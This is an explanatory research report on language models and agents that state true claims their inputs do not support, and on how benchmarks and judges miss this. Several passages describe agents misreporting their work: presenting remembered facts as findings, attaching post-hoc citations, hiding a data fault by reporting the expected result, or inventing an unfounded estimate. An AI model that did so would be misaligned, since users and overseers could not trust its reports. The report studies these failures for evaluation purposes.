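# Unfaithful but factual hallucinations in the outputs of language-model agents, and how they distort benchmark results

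## What is an unfaithful but factual hallucination?

An unfaithful but factual hallucination is a statement by a language model that is true but does not follow from the material the model was given. Suppose a researcher gives a model a table that records whether each patient smokes and whether each has lung cancer, and asks what the table shows. The model reports that the smokers have lung cancer more often than the non-smokers, and adds that the risk rises with the number of years a person has smoked. The second claim is true, but it does not follow from the table, which does not record how long anyone has smoked.

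Most discussion of hallucination concerns falsehoods, such as an invented quotation or a reference to a book that does not exist. The smoking report contains no falsehood about smoking, but it wrongly implies that these particular records show risk climbing with time. A researcher who believed that might mistakenly cite the table as new confirmation of the effect.

The model in the example is an agent, meaning a language model that takes actions, such as running code or searching the web, reads the results and then chooses its next action. *AgentHallu* (2026), a collection of 693 annotated agent runs, divides each run into steps made up of a thought, an action and an observation. An agent's inputs are everything the task allows it to use: the wording of the task, the documents and data that come with it, and whatever its tools return. Its memory is what it knows from training, also called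 parametric knowledge because it is stored in the model's numerical parameters. In the example, the table was an input, while the link between years of smoking and cancer came from memory. If the task had allowed a web search and the agent had found a study of smoking duration, the same sentence about risk would have had support. Whether a sentence is unfaithful therefore depends on the agent's inputs as well as on the sentence itself.

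A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, used to compare models. Many benchmarks use an answer score, which compares the final answer with a reference, regardless of how the agent reached it. When answers are too long or varied to compare mechanically, benchmark designers often use a judge model, a second language model instructed to grade the first one's output.

### Faithful and factual

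A claim is faithful if it follows from the inputs, even if they are wrong, and factual if it is true of the world, regardless of what the inputs contain. A claim can be both, neither, or only one of the two, which makes four cases. To illustrate all four with one table, suppose a clerk mistakenly entered patient 212, who smokes, as a non-smoker.

| | Factual | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful** | "Lung cancer is more common among the smokers in this table than among the non-smokers." | "Patient 212 does not smoke." |
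| **Unfaithful** | "The risk of lung cancer rises with the number of years a person has smoked." | "The risk of lung cancer is the same after one year of smoking as after thirty." |

If a clerk wrongly recorded patient 212 as a non-smoker, an agent that repeats the entry is faithful to its table but factually wrong. *A Survey of Automatic Hallucination Evaluation on Natural Language Generation* (Qi, Gui and colleagues, 2024) makes the same distinction using a news passage that gives the title of a Taylor Swift album as "1988" instead of "1989". A summary that repeats "1988" is faithful but false, while one that changes it to "1989" without noting the correction is factual but unfaithful.

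It is sometimes unclear whether a claim can be derived from its source, but the number of years someone smoked clearly can't be derived from a table that records smoking only as yes or no. The terminology causes more trouble. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) point out in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* that some authors measure factuality against the source document. "Factual" and "faithful" then mean the same thing, and the bottom-left cell of the table is empty. Researchers also call a model's stated reasoning "faithful" when it reflects the reasoning that produced its answer, but that is not the sense used here.

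### Why a fact-checker passes it

An ordinary hallucination is both unfaithful and false. *ConDABench* (2025), a test of language models on data analysis, gives a typical example in which a model's output states that, according to the dataset, sales rose 15% in 2020, when the dataset has no such figure or does not cover 2020. If the figure is also wrong, a reader can catch the error by checking either the dataset or the actual sales, whereas only checking the table would expose the smoking claim.

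Automatic fact-checkers generally compare statements with outside sources. *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes one, FActScore, which splits a long answer into atomic facts (single statements that one can check separately) and counts how many of them a reliable source supports. On biographies written by ChatGPT, the share was 58%. If FActScore checked the smoking report against a medical reference, it would find support for every statement and return a perfect score. The paper also describes SelfCheckGPT, which needs no outside source. It draws several answers from the model and compares them, on the assumption that facts the model has learned will stay fairly stable while invented details will vary. A true statement about smoking that the model has learned well should come out much the same each time, so SelfCheckGPT would probably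 pass it too.

Some definitions of hallucination, read literally, exclude true claims. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) first describes hallucination as "plausible yet nonfactual content", but its detailed categories are broader. Under "faithfulness hallucination", it includes a case where a user asks for a Spanish translation of the question "What is the capital of France?" and the model replies that the capital is Paris. The survey counts this true reply as a hallucination because the user asked for a translation.

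A grader can catch a true but unsupported claim only if it sees the inputs and has a reason to ignore whether the claim is true. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives its judge model the context and instructs it to mark unsupported content "even if the introduced information might be true in the real world". The smoking report should fail under that instruction.

A correctness score alone does not show whether a response is faithful to the evidence. *Orbit AI* (2026), an evaluation of tool-using agents on business questions, scores correctness and faithfulness separately because a response can contain the expected answer along with claims that the evidence does not support. An agent that admits evidence is missing may also be fully faithful and still get no credit for correctness.

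*GRACE* (2026), which checks reasoning step by step against a supplied context, partly shows how often unfaithful reasoning still leads to a correct answer. Of the reasoning traces with at least one unfaithful step, 49.5% ended in the correct answer. In one example, the model substituted a remembered fact that happened to agree with the answer key. In another, it made an error and later corrected itself. The 49.5% includes both kinds of case, so it doesn't measure how often the model answered from memory. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) comes closer to isolating memory by pairing contexts that differ only in the key information. When that information is missing, the model should decline to answer, so a correct answer may mean that it used what it already knew, though it could also be a lucky guess.

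### Intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination

Researchers also sort hallucinations by their relation to the source. Ji and colleagues call a hallucination intrinsic if it contradicts the source, and extrinsic if the source neither supports nor contradicts it. In one of their examples, the source is a table of basketball results in which the Houston Rockets have 18 wins and 5 losses. Giving the team's record as 18–4 is an intrinsic hallucination. Saying that Houston has won six of its last seven games is an extrinsic one, because season totals don't show the order of wins and losses. The claim about years of smoking is also extrinsic.

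Both extrinsic and intrinsic hallucinations can be true. Ji and colleagues say that extrinsic hallucinations are not always wrong and can add useful background, although most researchers treat them with caution because nobody can check them against the source. An intrinsic hallucination can be true when the source itself is mistaken. *Harmful Factuality* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student's essay that calls Confucius a US philosopher of the Civil War period. Asked to summarise the essay, a model writes that Confucius was a Chinese philosopher of the Spring and Autumn period. The summary is accurate about Confucius, but a teacher who read only the summary would not learn what the student had written.

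The patient table can produce the same result. Suppose a software fault swaps "yes" and "no" throughout the smoker column, so lung cancer appears concentrated among non-smokers. An agent that still reports more cancer among smokers has stated a medical truth but contradicted its own data. It has also hidden the fault, which an accurate reading of the table would have revealed at once.

Papers define these labels differently. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) agrees that hallucinated content can be factual, but it uses "extrinsic" for output that is inconsistent with the model's training data and "intrinsic" for output that the input contradicts or doesn't support. The claim about years of smoking, which is extrinsic under the older definitions from Ji and colleagues, is therefore intrinsic in *HalluLens*, because it agrees with the training data but the table doesn't support it.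 The rest of this report uses the older definitions.

In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) argue that such disagreements arise because researchers don't state what they count as the truth. In their example, a model is given a passage in which Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. When asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might call this reply a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while someone who studies general question answering might not, because the reply is true.

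They propose that every evaluation specify a reference world and a rule for resolving conflicts between sources. Each claim is then true, false or unknown, and an output counts as a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false. This definition works for the swapped column, because the agent's report is false when the table is the reference world. It doesn't work for the missing column, where the claim about years of smoking is true if the reference is the real world and unknown if it is the table. The claim would count as a hallucination only under a further rule that the table is complete and anything absent from it is false. A test for unsupported claims has to treat "unknown" as a separate kind of failure.

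### Origins in research on summaries

The word "hallucination" entered this field through machine translation. Liu and colleagues report that it first described translations unrelated to the source sentence, and whether those translations were true hardly mattered. The question of true hallucinations arose with automatic news summaries, because a summary can easily include a correct fact that isn't in the article.

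In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) measured how often this happens. They randomly chose 500 articles from the test set of XSum, a collection of BBC news articles, each paired with a one-sentence introduction by its journalist. Four summarising systems each wrote a sentence for every article, and the journalists' sentences made a fifth set. Three trained annotators compared each of the 2,500 sentences with its article and marked any words the article did not support. At least one word was marked in 1,869 of the machine summaries, and three annotators then judged whether each of these was true, with Wikipedia and Google Search to help.

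The best system was BERTS2S, which builds on the pretrained language model BERT. It hallucinated in 73.1% of its summaries, counting only words that all three annotators marked. Only 7.8% of its summaries (39 of 500) were unfaithful but factual. The other systems ranged from 2.6% to 5.4%. Most of the factual hallucinations were extrinsic, but 1.8% of BERTS2S's summaries were factual and contained intrinsic hallucinations. Maynez and colleagues attribute the system's lead to pretraining on large amounts of general text, which gives a model background knowledge to add.

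The journalists also hallucinated by this definition, because 76.9% of their sentences contained something the article did not support. Maynez and colleagues presumed those additions were true and did not check them. In one of their examples, the article mentions Barack Obama and the office of the president but never connects them, and the summary begins "President Obama". They class this as intrinsic because it recombines material from the article. But it would be extrinsic by the contradiction test of Ji and colleagues, since nothing in the article conflicts with it.

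A year later, Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, reported a much larger share of true hallucinations. They labelled all 2,838 entities (names, places, dates and numbers) in 800 summaries that BART, a newer pretrained model, generated from XSum articles.

| Label | Entities | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Not hallucinated | 1,921 | 67.69% |
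| Factual hallucination | 441 | 15.54% |
| Non-factual hallucination | 421 | 14.83% |
| Intrinsic hallucination | 55 | 1.94% |

They conclude that more than half of the hallucinated entities are factual. They excluded the intrinsic cases, which gives 441 of 862, or 51%. Including those cases lowers the share to 48%.

The unit of counting could explain much of the gap between 48% and the roughly one in nine that the BERTS2S figures imply. Maynez and colleagues accepted a summary as factual only if everything in it was true. In one of their examples, a system correctly supplies the year 2016 for a London mayoral election, which the article omits, but in the same sentence invents a Conservative MP called Zac Goldwin. The whole sentence counts as false, so the correct year is left out of the tally. Cao and colleagues would have scored the year and the name separately. The models also differed,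 so the two papers alone do not show that true hallucinations became more common between 2020 and 2021.

Cao and colleagues also trained a summariser to avoid false additions while leaving true ones alone. They first built a classifier based on how probable an entity is with and without the source article, and whether it appears in the article. They then penalised the summariser for entities classified as non-factual. As measured by the classifier, the share of factual entities rose from 82.8% under standard training to 90.1%, and the share of factual hallucinations rose from 21.4% to 24.0%. The second increase is small relative to the classifier's errors, since about 61% of the entities it labelled as factual hallucinations were labelled correctly. Still, there is no sign that the training reduced true but unsupported claims.

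Cao and colleagues considered this kind of hallucination a good result. In their leading example, an article about asylum seekers refers only to "Mr Juncker", and the summary expands this to "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". The additions are true, and they help a reader who has forgotten who Juncker is. Maynez and colleagues likewise accept hallucinations that improve a summary, provided that the result is factual given the document and background knowledge.

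Both arguments assume that the reader wants to know about the event. The researcher with the patient table wants to know what the records show, so a true sentence about years of smoking is a wrong answer for her purpose. Whether the agent should lose marks for it depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure.

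## When does a claim follow from what the agent was given?

A claim *c* is derivable from inputs *I*, given permitted background *B*, if a competent reader who has only *I* and *B* would accept *c*. For the patient table, *I* is the table and the researcher's question, and *B* is whatever else the reader is allowed to use, such as English and the ability to count. This reader would accept that lung cancer is more common among the smokers in the table, but would have no reason to accept that the risk rises with years of smoking.

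Readers find it hard to set aside what they already know about smoking. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev et al., 2021) addresses this by defining a statement *s* as attributable to an identified source *P* if a "generic hearer" would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to *P*, *s*". A doctor who agrees that risk rises with years of smoking still won't agree that it does so according to this table.

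The hearer judges the full meaning of a statement in its context. If a user asks how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out and the system answers "25 years old", the hearer tests the statement that Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* was released. Rashkin and colleagues also told their annotators to apply the test strictly. One human-written reference answer in their data describes "You'll Never Walk Alone" as a song from the 1945 musical *Carousel*. The source, a passage about Liverpool Football Club, names the musical but gives no year, so the annotators rejected the answer even though the date is right.

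### From paraphrase to specialist knowledge

Paraphrase is the easy case and the most common. In *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) had annotators classify 2,044 sentences from summaries by language models. About 61% restated something explicit in the document, and another 13% followed from the document without being stated in it. A definition that allowed only paraphrase would wrongly exclude that 13%.

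Even supported claims often require a reader to combine several facts. In *FactCG*, Lei, Li and colleagues (2025) use the same "according to" test. They took supported claims that models had written from documents and used GPT-4o to count how many connected relations in the document each claim drew on. Depending on the task, 49% to 57% of the claims drew on two or more.

Arithmetic usually counts as derivation. Harrison was born in February 1943 and the album came out in November 1968, so a reader with both dates can work out that he was 25. Another example from Rashkin and colleagues is less clear. The source gives running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes for three films, and the claim is that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The sum is correct, but the reader also has to know that these three films make up the trilogy, and that fact is part of *B*.

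Whether a statistical claim follows from the data depends on how far it goes beyond them. Suppose a table covers 20 smokers, three of whom have lung cancer, and 20 non-smokers, one of whom does. A reader can conclude that lung cancer is more common among the smokers in this table. But a reader who knew nothing else about smoking should not conclude that it is more common among smokers in general, although this is true. If the four cases had fallen among the 40 people at random, a gap at least this wide, in either direction, would occur about 60% of the time. If the table had ten times as many people and the same percentages, chance would produce such a gap less than once in 500 times. The reader could then accept the general claim, provided that the people in the table were a fair sample. The claim that smoking *causes* lung cancer would need further assumptions about how smokers and non-smokers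 differ in other ways.

Because the definition depends on a "chosen level of confidence", two judges with the same table and the same knowledge of statistics can disagree if one demands stronger evidence.

People disagree more about common-sense inferences than about arithmetic. Rashkin and colleagues compared their trained annotators with two experts on a small sample of answers. Most of the disagreements about attribution concerned names. In one document, for example, the sentence about a charity's founding gives only the surname "mayer", while the answer names the founder as John Mayer. The annotators accepted the answer as attributable to the document, but the experts did not.

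Whether a claim seems to follow from a source can also depend on the reader's specialist knowledge. In an example from Ding and colleagues, a newspaper article reports that the golfer Jack Nicklaus collected his sixth green jacket in 1986, and a summary states that he won the Masters Tournament six times. Only readers who know that the winner of the Masters receives a green jacket will find the summary fully supported. The patient table would raise the same problem if it had a column headed "pack-years". One pack-year means smoking a pack of cigarettes a day for a year, and a reader would have to know this to use the column to compare people's total exposure. Rashkin and colleagues avoided such cases by letting annotators set aside any source that required expert knowledge. A benchmark for agents that analyse scientific data can't do that, because it would lose nearly all of its sources.

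### How much background to permit

If *B* is too broad, the definition fails, because a reader whose permitted background includes all of medicine would accept the claim about years of smoking whatever the table contained.

Ding and colleagues run into a version of this problem. They introduce a label, "Out-Dependent", for sentences that need outside knowledge. Let *D* be the document and *E* be knowledge of the world, leaving out knowledge of the language itself. A sentence *s* is Out-Dependent if *D* does not imply *s*, but *D* and *E* together do:

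*D* ⊭ *s* and (*E* ∪ *D*) ⊨ *s*

The claim that Nicklaus won the Masters six times fits this definition. It needs the article for the number of jackets and background knowledge for what a jacket means. The claim about years of smoking also fits, because anything that *E* implies on its own is also implied by *E* and *D* together, but it would be just as acceptable without the table.

A benchmark that scores conclusions drawn from evidence must therefore also require that a reader with only *B* would not accept *c*. Background may then help a reader interpret the inputs, but it can't supply the whole conclusion.

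The choice of *B* affects many verdicts. Ding and colleagues found that about 9% of summary sentences were Out-Dependent, while 15% were unfaithful on any reading. A judge would pass roughly 83% of the sentences if all outside knowledge were permitted and 74% if none were. Annotators had to cite a reliable web page for every Out-Dependent sentence, so the 9% also estimates the share of sentences that were true but not supported by the document alone. For GPT-5, one of the newest models they tested, the choice of *B* mattered more than outright fabrication. Only 6% of its sentences were clearly unfaithful, but 16% fell into the uncertain group, which across the whole dataset consists almost entirely of Out-Dependent sentences.

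Few benchmarks state such a rule. Ding and colleagues compared ten earlier benchmarks and found that eight did not account for disagreements among annotators about outside knowledge. One of the other two is FaithBench, whose definitions they consider too vague to apply consistently.

### Two benchmarks that label true additions

Bao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FaithBench*, illustrate a true hallucination with a passage containing the statement "water has a smell". A summary stating that water is odourless is factual, but it is unfaithful to the passage. Their benchmark consists of summaries by ten models, chosen because automatic detectors disagreed about them. Human annotators marked suspect words in each summary with one of three labels:

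- "Benign" marks a clear hallucination that a reader would accept or welcome because world knowledge, common sense or logic supports it.
- "Questionable" marks wording that some people would call a hallucination and others would not.
- "Unwanted" marks any other clear hallucination.

The labels can overlap, as in the example of the odourless water. The claim could be labelled "benign" because world knowledge supports it, but also "unwanted" because it contradicts the passage.

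The annotators' decisions about background knowledge are also hard to reconcile. One passage named only the director and writers of *Finding Dory*. When a summary called it a film, the annotators labelled the addition benign. Another passage reported 77,984 confirmed "cases" across China and other countries as of 22 February 2020. When a summary called them cases of "the disease", the annotators labelled the addition unwanted, reasoning that a reader could not infer it with certainty. Yet the addition is true, and most adults could identify the outbreak from the date and the places.

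On average across the ten models, about 10% of summaries contained a benign hallucination and nothing worse, ranging from 5% for Phi-3-mini to 21% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models' ranking changes depending on whether these count as hallucinations, as the rates for three of them show.

| Model | Unwanted only | Unwanted or questionable | Any hallucination, including benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.3% (1st) | 52.5% (1st) | 65.6% (joint 2nd) |
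| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44.3% (2nd) | 54.1% (2nd) | 62.3% (1st) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49.2% (4th) | 62.3% (5th) | 83.6% (joint 7th) |

The rates are high because the benchmark contains only difficult cases, and all ten models date from 2024 or earlier. Still, changing only the rule about acceptable additions drops Claude 3.5 Sonnet from fourth to joint seventh.

Bao and colleagues measured agreement between annotators with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.748 for telling consistent summaries from unwanted hallucinations. Counting benign cases as consistent lowered it to 0.679, and adding "questionable" as a third category lowered it to 0.58. They give no separate figure for "benign", but they describe agreement on both "benign" and "questionable" as low. These figures were measured after the annotators had discussed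 their disagreements. Before the discussion, alpha was sometimes as low as 0.

*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) applies a stricter rule, under which any span of text that the supplied material doesn't support is a hallucination, even if it is true. Its corpus contains nearly 18,000 responses from six models that used supplied material to answer questions, describe businesses or summarise news. Annotators added the label *implicit_true* to unsupported spans that were absent from the material but might be truthful, such as a statement that a restaurant takes credit cards when its record doesn't mention payment. The label means only that a span could be true, so the number of labelled spans is not a count of confirmed facts.

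It applies to 1,928 of the 14,289 hallucinated spans, or 13.5%. The totals for the three tasks differ widely.

| Task | Hallucinated spans | Possibly true | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 2,927 | 846 | 28.9% |
| Describing a business from data | 9,290 | 907 | 9.8% |
| Summarising news | 2,072 | 175 | 8.4% |

The questions concerned daily life, such as how to prepare for an ultrasound, and a model's training data probably covers such topics better than it covers a particular restaurant. This could explain why the share is highest for question answering. The additions violated the prompt for that task, which told models to rely strictly on three passages and to reply that they could not answer if the passages lacked the information.

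Niu and colleagues also had to decide what an empty field means. Some business records contain the value "null" for a feature such as outdoor seating, and models often wrote that the business did not have the feature. The annotators counted this as a hallucination, because elsewhere in the data an explicit "False" or "No" marks a missing feature. Of GPT-4's 354 hallucinated spans in the business descriptions, 209 were of this kind. If the annotators had accepted "null" as "no", GPT-4's count would have fallen by 59% without any change in its output. Blank cells are also common in medical tables, so anyone testing an agent on such tables needs to decide in advance how the agent should read the blanks.

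### What counts as input for an agent

A model writing a summary is given a document and an instruction, but an agent's inputs grow as it works. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a test of hallucination in agents, divides an agent's inputs into three parts: the task instructions, the history of the agent's actions and their results, and its current observations of its environment. An agent is unfaithful to its instructions if it goes beyond what they allow, to its history if it repeats a completed step, and to its observations if it tries to click a button that isn't on the page.

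A claim may therefore be unsupported at one step and supported at a later one. Suppose the agent with the patient table makes a claim in its notes about years of smoking and only afterwards finds a study that supports it. A judge who sees only the table and the final report would mark the claim wrong, while one who sees the whole run could mark it right.

Liu and colleagues ask benchmark designers to specify a reference world, what a model can see, and a rule for conflicts. Agents often meet conflicts, as when the instructions tell an agent to click "Submit" on a payment form that has only "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel" buttons. Their rule is that the page overrides the instructions, so an agent that claims to see a "Submit" button is hallucinating. The same rule would help if the researcher's instructions mentioned a column for years of smoking that the table didn't have.

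*MIRAGE-Bench* has no category for a claim that is unsupported but true. Zhang and colleagues treat hallucinated actions as a subset of wrong actions, which are those that lead to a failed or unwanted result. In one of their cases, an agent has to ask a colleague for permission to delete code repositories. When an unexpected question comes up, the agent gives an estimate of "1-2 weeks", which has no basis in its task or anything it has seen. If the estimate had turned out to be right, it would still have been unfounded, but it would not have fit a definition that requires a bad outcome.

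### When a remembered fact comes back as evidence

Agents often keep notes, and a note can make a remembered fact look like a finding. Suppose the agent with the patient table writes "risk rises with years of smoking" from memory in a file called "findings" early in its run. Twenty steps later, it opens the file and repeats the sentence in its report. The sentence is now in the agent's history and in the result of a tool call. A judge who counts everything in those places as input will call the report faithful.

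A judge can trace each claim back to material that came from outside the agent, such as the task text, a supplied file, or a tool result that the agent did not write. A note copied accurately from a supplied table has the same support as the table, but a note written from memory has no support, even if the agent reads it back later.

The same applies to code. If a script counts the cancer cases among smokers in the table, its output is evidence about the table. But if the agent types a remembered risk ratio into a script and prints it, the output is still a remembered number. If a script combines the two, for example by multiplying the number of smokers in the table by a remembered risk, the result is derivable only if *B* permits the remembered figure.

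When several agents work together, whether a claim is supported also depends on whose inputs the judge considers. If one agent tells another that "the table shows that risk rises with years of smoking" when the table doesn't show this, the second agent can repeat the claim faithfully because the message is one of its inputs. The system as a whole has still made an unsupported claim. A benchmark that scores the system should therefore trace claims back past the messages between its agents.

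*Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* tested how such claims change as agents pass them along. The experiment took claims from an existing fact-checking dataset, using ones that Wikipedia neither supported nor contradicted, and passed each through a chain of five agents. Every agent had to write a "verified summary" for the next, although none received any new evidence. After each stage, an automatic check measured the share of the text's factual statements that went beyond the original claim and any available evidence.

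When the same model filled all five positions, this share rose from 20.7% after the first agent to 31.1% after the fifth. In a chain of five different models, it rose from 6.0% to 59.0%, with the largest jump at the fourth model. By the end of the mixed chain, 31.3% of outputs still meant the same as the original claim.

In another version of the experiment, agents passed on each claim with a record of its support status, source, evidence and history. In the chains built from a single model, added detail then stayed at or below 2.1%, and at least 96.9% of outputs kept the original meaning. Part of the improvement could come from the format, since these agents filled in a structured record while the others wrote free text. Depending on the stage, 6% to 16% of outputs failed to preserve the records completely.

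All five models were small, with between 4 and 8 billion parameters, so the size of the effect may not carry over to the larger models that people now use as agents. The measure also treats the original claim as a source, so an agent that repeats this unsupported claim unchanged counts as adding no unsupported detail. The experiment therefore shows how embellishments build up around an unsupported claim, but not how often agents come to treat the claim itself as established.

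### Support and use

The word "grounded" can mean that the inputs support a claim or that they led the agent to make it. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) draws a similar distinction between corroborative attributions, which identify sources that support an output, and contributive attributions, which identify training material that helped to cause it. For the inputs an agent receives during a task, a support check determines whether they establish the claim, and a use test determines whether they caused the agent to make it.

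Each of the four possible combinations can produce a true statement about smoking.

| Do the inputs support the claim? | Did they produce it? | Example | Judged by support | Judged by use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The agent counts the rows and reports more lung cancer among the smokers in the table. | Faithful | Faithful |
| Yes | No | The agent reports the same thing from general knowledge without opening the table. | Faithful | Unfaithful |
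| No | Yes | An agent that knows nothing about smoking sees three cases against one in the 40-person table and concludes that smokers in general have more lung cancer. | Unfaithful | Faithful |
| No | No | The agent adds from memory that risk rises with years of smoking. | Unfaithful | Unfaithful |

In this report, a claim is faithful if what the agent was given supports it, so the claims in the last two rows are unfaithful but factual hallucinations. As the third row shows, such claims can come from reading too much into weak data as well as from memory.

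The agent that never opened the table made a supported claim but did not draw it from evidence. Citing the table afterwards would be post-rationalisation, which means answering from memory and then attaching a source that happens to agree. Only the first row is a fully grounded conclusion, because the claim can be derived from the inputs and the agent did derive it from them.

Rashkin and colleagues found that a source can support an answer it played no part in producing. They trained one set of models to answer questions using the conversation but not the document that contained the answer. About 15% of the responses were still understandable and fully attributable to that document. The facts may have come from training, earlier turns in the conversation or guesswork, but a support check would have passed these responses regardless.

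An agent may also rely only partly on what it was given. It may know that smoking is linked to lung cancer, open the table, see the expected pattern and report it. Its memory and the table both support the claim, and it might have made the claim with either one alone. The wording of the claim doesn't show how much the table contributed, so a use test has to change or remove the table and check whether the claim changes.

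## Why do models state true things that their inputs do not show?

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next word, and each prediction combines information from its inputs with what the model learned in training. Most models alternate two kinds of layer. Attention layers bring information forward from earlier in the text, such as the rows of the patient table. Feed-forward layers process each word separately. They also store most of the model's factual knowledge, as Huang, Liu and colleagues explain in *ParamMute* (2025). Both kinds of layer contribute to the same prediction, so a claim's wording doesn't show whether it came from the inputs or from training.

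A model can take a claim from memory when its inputs lack the information, as in the version of the earlier patient table with no column for years of smoking. It can also do so when the inputs suggest an answer without establishing it, as with the four cancer cases among 40 people, or when they contradict what the model learned, as with the swapped smokers and non-smokers.

### Missing and suggestive evidence

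When a table doesn't list years of smoking, it contains nothing that conflicts with the fact the model remembers. But even an irrelevant input can interfere with recall. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) describes an experiment by Cheng and colleagues in which six models received an unrelated passage before questions they could otherwise answer. In more than 60% of cases, the models no longer gave the answer they had learned.

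A passage on the right topic can prompt an answer that it doesn't support. *FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2025) includes a passage stating that 12.8% of commuters in Dallas carpooled in 2015 and 3.5% used public transport. The question is which group was larger in 2009. "Carpooling" is a sensible guess and may be true, but the passage doesn't establish it.

Ming and colleagues made about 2,400 test cases by rewriting passages to remove the evidence for the answer. They told 18 models to reply "unknown" if the passage lacked the information. Every model scored between 13.6 and 68.4 percentage points lower than it had on the original passages. Phi-3-medium had the largest drop, from 75.8% to 7.4%. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier.

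*Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* found a similar problem in Llama-3.1-8B, which answered 56.6% of questions that required several facts even when the context lacked key information. One version of the model was then trained on multi-fact questions with enough evidence and single-fact questions without it. Afterwards, it wrongly declined 62% of the single-fact questions that it could have answered from the context, and still answered 63% of the multi-fact questions that it should have declined. It had apparently learned to decide by question type rather than by checking the evidence. Training on the same question with and without the necessary evidence cut unsupported answers to multi-fact questions to 18.1%.

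### Familiar and fictitious documents

An answer given without enough evidence could be a memory or a guess. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate memory by comparing familiar documents with invented ones. They took 100 documents, mostly Wikipedia introductions to famous subjects, and wrote 12 questions about each. They then made ten fictitious versions of each document by replacing its names, dates and numbers. They used rules to keep each version coherent. For example, the numbers of dead and injured still added up to the total casualties, and events stayed in order.

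The questions require the same reasoning for the original and fictitious documents, but only the originals contain facts that a model could have learned in training. The test covered nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two versions of Qwen3.5. The table shows how their accuracy changed when fictitious documents replaced the originals.

| Type of question | Range of changes across models, in percentage points | Statistically significant changes |
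|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, with an answer that differs between versions | −8.1 to −6.5 | All nine models |
| Finding a stated answer that differs between versions | −9.3 to −1.9 | Six models |
| Reasoning, with an answer that stays the same | −6.0 to +1.5 | Three models, all decreases |
| Reasoning, with the necessary evidence missing | −5.5 to +4.2 | A few models, in both directions |

The first row is strong evidence that familiar material helps models answer correctly. The evidence in the last row is much less clear. If models fill gaps from memory, they should decline more often when the document is fictitious, because they have nothing to remember. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct did so, improving by 4.2 points, and Gemma-4 improved by 2.3, but OLMo-3-7B-Think got 5.5 points worse. All three changes were significant. Tighidet and colleagues see a non-significant hint that familiar material makes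 models less willing to decline. But on the reasoning questions, five of the nine models declined correctly less often when the document was fictitious.

Memory could still be a source of extra claims in longer answers. *MemoReason* uses direct questions with short answers, whereas the agent with the patient table writes a report and can add an unrequested sentence about years of smoking.

Tighidet and colleagues also tested whether models answer from memory. If a model does this with a fictitious document, its wrong answer should match the correct answer for the original document. On reasoning questions, this happened in 1.0% to 3.2% of failures, depending on the model. The invented names might have kept the models from recalling the originals, so the researchers repeated the test on four models with the real names restored and only the numbers and dates changed. The rate was still low,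 at 2.0% to 3.2%.

Familiarity therefore seems to help models work with a document in some way other than supplying the final answer. The researchers did not identify how it helps. In the one model they checked, they also found no clear relationship between how often a document's names appeared in training data and how much accuracy fell when the names changed.

### Correcting the source

When the inputs contradict the model's memory, the answer shows which one the model used. Li and colleagues, whose paper *Harmful Factuality* includes the essay about Confucius, used two methods to alter names and other entities in 1,000 Wikipedia texts.

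The "soft" method represents an entity as a vector *v*, a list of numbers that encodes its meaning in the language model BERT. It then adds random noise:

*v̂* = *v* + *αδ*

Here *δ* is noise from a standard normal distribution and *α* controls its size. The method replaces the entity with the word whose vector is most similar to *v̂*, so "Einstein" might become "Bohr". The "hard" method instead uses a language model to generate a plausible replacement of the same type, such as Isaac Newton for Albert Einstein.

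Eight models summarised the altered texts, rephrased them and answered questions about them. For summaries and rephrasings, a program sorted the treatment of each altered entity into one of four outcomes:

- "Harmful factuality" means that the output contains the original entity but not the altered one.
- "Faithfulness adherence" means that it contains only the altered entity.
- "Dual presence" means that it contains both, as in "Mount Everest, not Kilimanjaro".
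- "Entity omission" means that it contains neither.

With soft alterations, GPT-4o restored the true entity in 5.35% of summarisation cases and GPT-4o-mini in 2.81%. These rates are low partly because a summary leaves out most of a text. GPT-4o omitted both versions of the entity in 83% of cases. When it mentioned at least one version, it gave only the true one about 32% of the time, compared with 19% for GPT-4o-mini.

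Omissions also affect how much an entity's position appears to matter. Li and colleagues report that GPT-4o restored 11.81% of entities from the first quarter of a text but only 0.97% from the last quarter. They suggest that models may pay more attention to the beginning, or that Wikipedia articles put important information there. But GPT-4o also mentioned early entities far more often, as the table shows.

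| Position in the text | Restored, out of all altered entities | Mentioned in either form | Restored, out of those mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 11.81% | 29.06% | 41% |
| Middle half | 2.35% | 7.47% | 31% |
| Last quarter | 0.97% | 4.72% | 21% |

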